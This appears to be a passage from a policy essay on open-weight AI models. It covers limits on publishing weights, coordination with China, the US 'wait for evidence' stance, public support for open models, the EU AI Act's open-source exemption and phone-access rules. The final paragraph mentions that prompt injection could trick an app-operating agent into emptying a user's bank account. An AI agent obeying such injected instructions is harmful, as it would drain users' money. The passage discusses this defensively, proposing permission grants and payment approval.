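Governments could limit the release of the most capable weights. In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle path between full release and no release for powerful open-weight models. The main argument for a limit is that publication can't be undone, whereas a government that mistakenly delays a safe model can later allow its release. A limit could also be narrow enough to exempt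 every model that fits on a laptop.

A limit on publishing weights wouldn't achieve much if only one country adopted it. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from China, and an American rule would stop American laboratories from publishing while their Chinese rivals carried on. People could still download the Chinese models, and the supply of open-weight models would become more concentrated. The policy therefore needs an agreement that includes China, or at least a Chinese government that also sees a danger in letting anyone have these models.

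A second approach is to wait for better evidence. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models and prepare to act, but not restrict the models yet. At the time, nobody had shown that open models gave attackers much that they couldn't get elsewhere. A ban would have had definite drawbacks, and the harms it was meant to prevent were uncertain. Results such as the Firefox attacks make that position harder to defend, at least for hacking. A government that is serious about this approach should say in advance which test results would lead it to restrict open models.

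Others want governments to support open models. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle argues that the United States may benefit from investing in frontier models, because poorer countries will turn to open models and might otherwise find only Chinese ones. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also encouraged open weights. Jamison and Yu's estimate gives an economic reason for support. A developer who bears the full cost and receives less than half of it back in the short term will probably publish less than would be good for everyone. Public money could also fund more laboratories. In the worked example, having five suppliers instead of one lowered the index for training from about 2,310 to 1,810.

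The EU's AI Act encourages openness by exempting open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, point out that the definition of "open-source" remains ambiguous and affects developers' incentives. Developers have little reason to publish their training data if publishing the weights alone earns the exemption, but some may publish nothing if the standard is too strict.

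Rules on access to devices address gatekeepers' control over them. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Apple and Google to let other companies' products work with the phone features that their own products use. Frontier Economics says smaller companies will struggle unless the environment for AI on devices is truly open and interoperable. Without such rules, a person could download any model and still find that only the phone maker's assistant can read messages, check the calendar and book appointments.

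Apple responds that its restrictions protect users. This is a serious argument for restricting agents, because prompt injection could trick an app that can operate other apps into emptying a bank account. A rule could let users grant each permission separately and require their approval for payments, which is roughly how Meta's and nanoMuse's agents already work. The phone maker would then have to hold its own assistant to the same conditions.
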